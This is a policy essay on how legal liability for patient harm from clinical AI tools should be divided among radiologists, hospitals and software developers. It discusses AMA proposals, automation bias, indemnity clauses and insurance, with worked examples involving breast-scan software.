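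Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) that physicians face an almost superhuman expectation to know when to trust AI and when to override it. Suppose software raises 100 alarms and half are false. A radiologist who judges 90% of each kind correctly dismisses 45 false alarms and 5 real ones. Each of those 5 patients can show a jury that the software was right and she was wrong. If she orders more tests for all 100, she misses none of the 50 real cases, but 50 healthy people have tests they didn't need. Testing everyone therefore protects her best, even though the hospital employs her to judge which alarms are real.

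Doctors have always had to decide how far to trust a blood test or a colleague's opinion, so expecting them to do the same with software isn't entirely new. That expectation is most unreasonable when nobody has told them which mistakes the software tends to make.

### The case for holding one person responsible

Concentrating responsibility on the professional has advantages for patients. A woman whose cancer was missed knows which radiologist signed the report, but probably not who chose the software's threshold or whether its training data included scans like hers. If the law divides responsibility among three parties, each has a reason to blame the other two, and she may need three sets of experts to answer them.

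Holding the professional responsible can also reward care where it has the most direct effect. A developer can reduce a tool's average number of misses, but only the radiologist can recheck a particular patient's scan. At a panel of the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the US, a panellist named Curtis said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", Medical Economics reports. Curtis said the law should therefore make developers reveal exactly what their tools can and can't do.

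However, the care other people take also matters. Making the radiologist pay gives a software company no reason to test its product on more scanners. Evidence on whether accountability makes professionals check more carefully is mixed, and accountability can't help with a scan they never receive.

Patients can have one person to question without that person bearing all the liability. The radiologist can explain what she saw and why she reported the scan as clear, while the hospital or the tool's maker pays for its own faults. The law can also let a patient claim the full amount from one defendant, as the EU's new directive does for defective products, so the patient doesn't have to wait for the defendants to settle their shares.

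### The AMA's proposals and a compulsory tool

The AMA set out its position in several documents in late 2026. A framework published on 13 October covers agentic AI, which acts more independently than a narrow tool. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria would also suit narrow tools and closely match the control and knowledge conditions.

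An issue brief later that month assigned separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the brief's argument that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control.

The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. According to Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA now wants laws that would:

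- protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its advice
- make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products
- make hospitals, insurers and others responsible for harmful errors that result from tools they require
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance

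The AMA represents doctors, and its list predictably moves liability away from them. Some of these laws would still be good for patients. A compulsory tool is a useful test case because the professional did not choose to use it. Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to read breast scans with software that marks suspicious areas. The software fails to mark a cancer, and a radiologist who has searched the whole scan also misses it.

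The protection for physicians who used a product as intended would probably cover her, which seems fair. It shouldn't cover a colleague who glanced only at the marks, because the makers of flagging tools intend radiologists to read the whole scan. A law would have to make this clear.

The protection for rejecting advice could go too far. Suppose the software marks the cancer correctly and the radiologist dismisses the mark without looking. The software wasn't defective, so the patient has no good claim against its maker. If the law also protects the radiologist, the patient may have nobody to sue, since a hospital is usually liable for its staff only if one of them was negligent. A narrower rule would reduce the penalty for disagreement without excusing carelessness. Rejecting a tool's advice wouldn't in itself show negligence, but the court would still ask whether the radiologist had a reasonable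 basis for rejecting it.

A law that protects a surgeon from lawsuits if she declines to use an AI tool does little for her if the hospital can dismiss her for declining. She would also need employment protection.

### Making the party that requires a tool responsible

The proposal to hold hospitals responsible for compulsory tools places liability with the people who chose to require them. Proving that an error "results" from the requirement may be difficult, though, because a radiologist who missed a cancer while using the software might also have missed it without the software.

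In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers found 71% of the cancers that the software hadn't marked when they worked without it, and 39% when they used it. At those rates, they would miss 29 of 100 such cancers without the software and 61 with it. If we assume that the software never helped anyone find a cancer it hadn't marked, it caused 32 of the 61 misses, or 52%. On these figures, a patient who had to show that the requirement more likely than not caused the miss would only just succeed, and an experiment with ten readers is far too small to support such a fine distinction.

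A law could avoid this difficulty by basing liability on whether the hospital tested the tool with its own radiologists before requiring its use. A hospital that found such a fall in sensitivity and changed nothing would have a weak defence, whatever the exact probability for one patient. Causation would also be easier to prove if the required software had removed the scan, because the radiologist's attention would not matter.

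Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to bear the burden of monitoring AI systems. Bettelheim reports that hospitals argue many systems are "black boxes", which makes flaws hard to find. This is a good defense against a claim about a hidden flaw that only the developer could have discovered, but not against a claim that the hospital allowed 20 seconds for each scan or never measured how its staff performed with the tool. A hospital can count the cancers its radiologists miss without understanding how the model works.

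Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

### Insurance for developers

Compulsory insurance would make a patient who wins a case against a developer more likely to be paid. A small company that charges $5 a scan and whose software reads 20,000 scans a year has annual revenue of $100,000, so a single award of $1 million could bankrupt it. A larger company whose software reads a million scans a year could cover the same award with $1 from each scan.

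Insurance might also make tools safer if insurers charge developers more when their tools perform badly in tests. Insurers would need the test results to do this, so the AMA's demand for disclosure supports its demand for insurance. If insurers charge every developer the same premium, careful companies will subsidise careless ones.

But insurance pays only if the developer is liable. In the case of the compulsory tool, a court might find that the software performed as the developer had promised and that failing to mark one cancer didn't make it defective. The developer's insurer would then owe nothing.

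Bettelheim reports no direct response to the insurance proposal from AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers. The group wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching monitoring to risk makes sense, but a tool's risk depends partly on how hospitals use it, which a developer can't learn from tests done before the sale.

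### Contracts that move liability

A contract can shift the cost of a court judgment from the party found liable to someone else. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover claims against the other. Suppose a court orders a software maker to pay a patient $1 million because its product was defective, but the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker for any claim that arises from using the software. The patient still gets $1 million, but the hospital has to repay the maker. The maker, which could have corrected the defect, may lose a customer but bears none of the $1 million cost.

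Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October issue brief on liability targets vendors' indemnity clauses. One argument for leaving such clauses alone is that hospitals and software companies are businesses, and a hospital may prefer to accept more risk for a lower price. But a hospital can judge whether the price is fair only if it knows how often the software fails, and the maker may have kept that information to itself. The radiologist who must use the software usually has no part in the negotiation.

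A sensible limit would stop makers from passing on the cost of their own defects but let a hospital agree to pay for problems it creates. For example, it is reasonable for a hospital to cover claims that result from its changing the threshold against the maker's instructions.

A ban on indemnity clauses would leave other clauses in place, such as the one in the Alabama case that left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. Such a clause may be accurate if the tool lets the radiologist examine every scan. If the contract says the radiologist makes every decision but the software withholds half the scans, a court should give more weight to how the work was done than to the contract.

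### Sharing liability

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a division of liability in which the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that people use correctly, and clinicians are liable when a tool only assists them. It says the clinicians are liable because they are fully capable of assessing the case independently. Experiments on automation bias make this doubtful, since an assistive tool can make experts worse at finding what the tool misses. The review ultimately favours strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, with responsibility spread more widely.

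Suppose the maker of the compulsory tool knew that it often missed cancers in dense breast tissue and didn't tell the hospital. The hospital required the software without testing it, and the radiologist read the scan carefully. A court using the AMA's four criteria might assign 60% of a $1 million award to the maker, 40% to the hospital and nothing to the radiologist. If she had been answering messages while she read, she would deserve a share too, because the requirement to use the software didn't stop her from reading the scan carefully.

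How much the patient recovers depends on whether every defendant can pay. Suppose she is awarded $1 million, and the maker, which is responsible for $600,000 of it, is bankrupt. Under one rule, each defendant owes only its own share, so she loses $600,000. Under another, she can collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, which then has to try to recover $600,000 from the maker. The second rule is better for the patient but could make hospitals reluctant to buy from small developers. Compulsory insurance would ease the problem under either rule.

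Sharing liability can be expensive. No measurement shows whether the maker's share should be 50% or 60%, and lawyers and experts may use up much of the money arguing about it. For small claims, it might be cheaper to make the hospital pay first and settle the shares with the maker later, since the hospital chose the tool, employs the radiologist and is easy for the patient to find.
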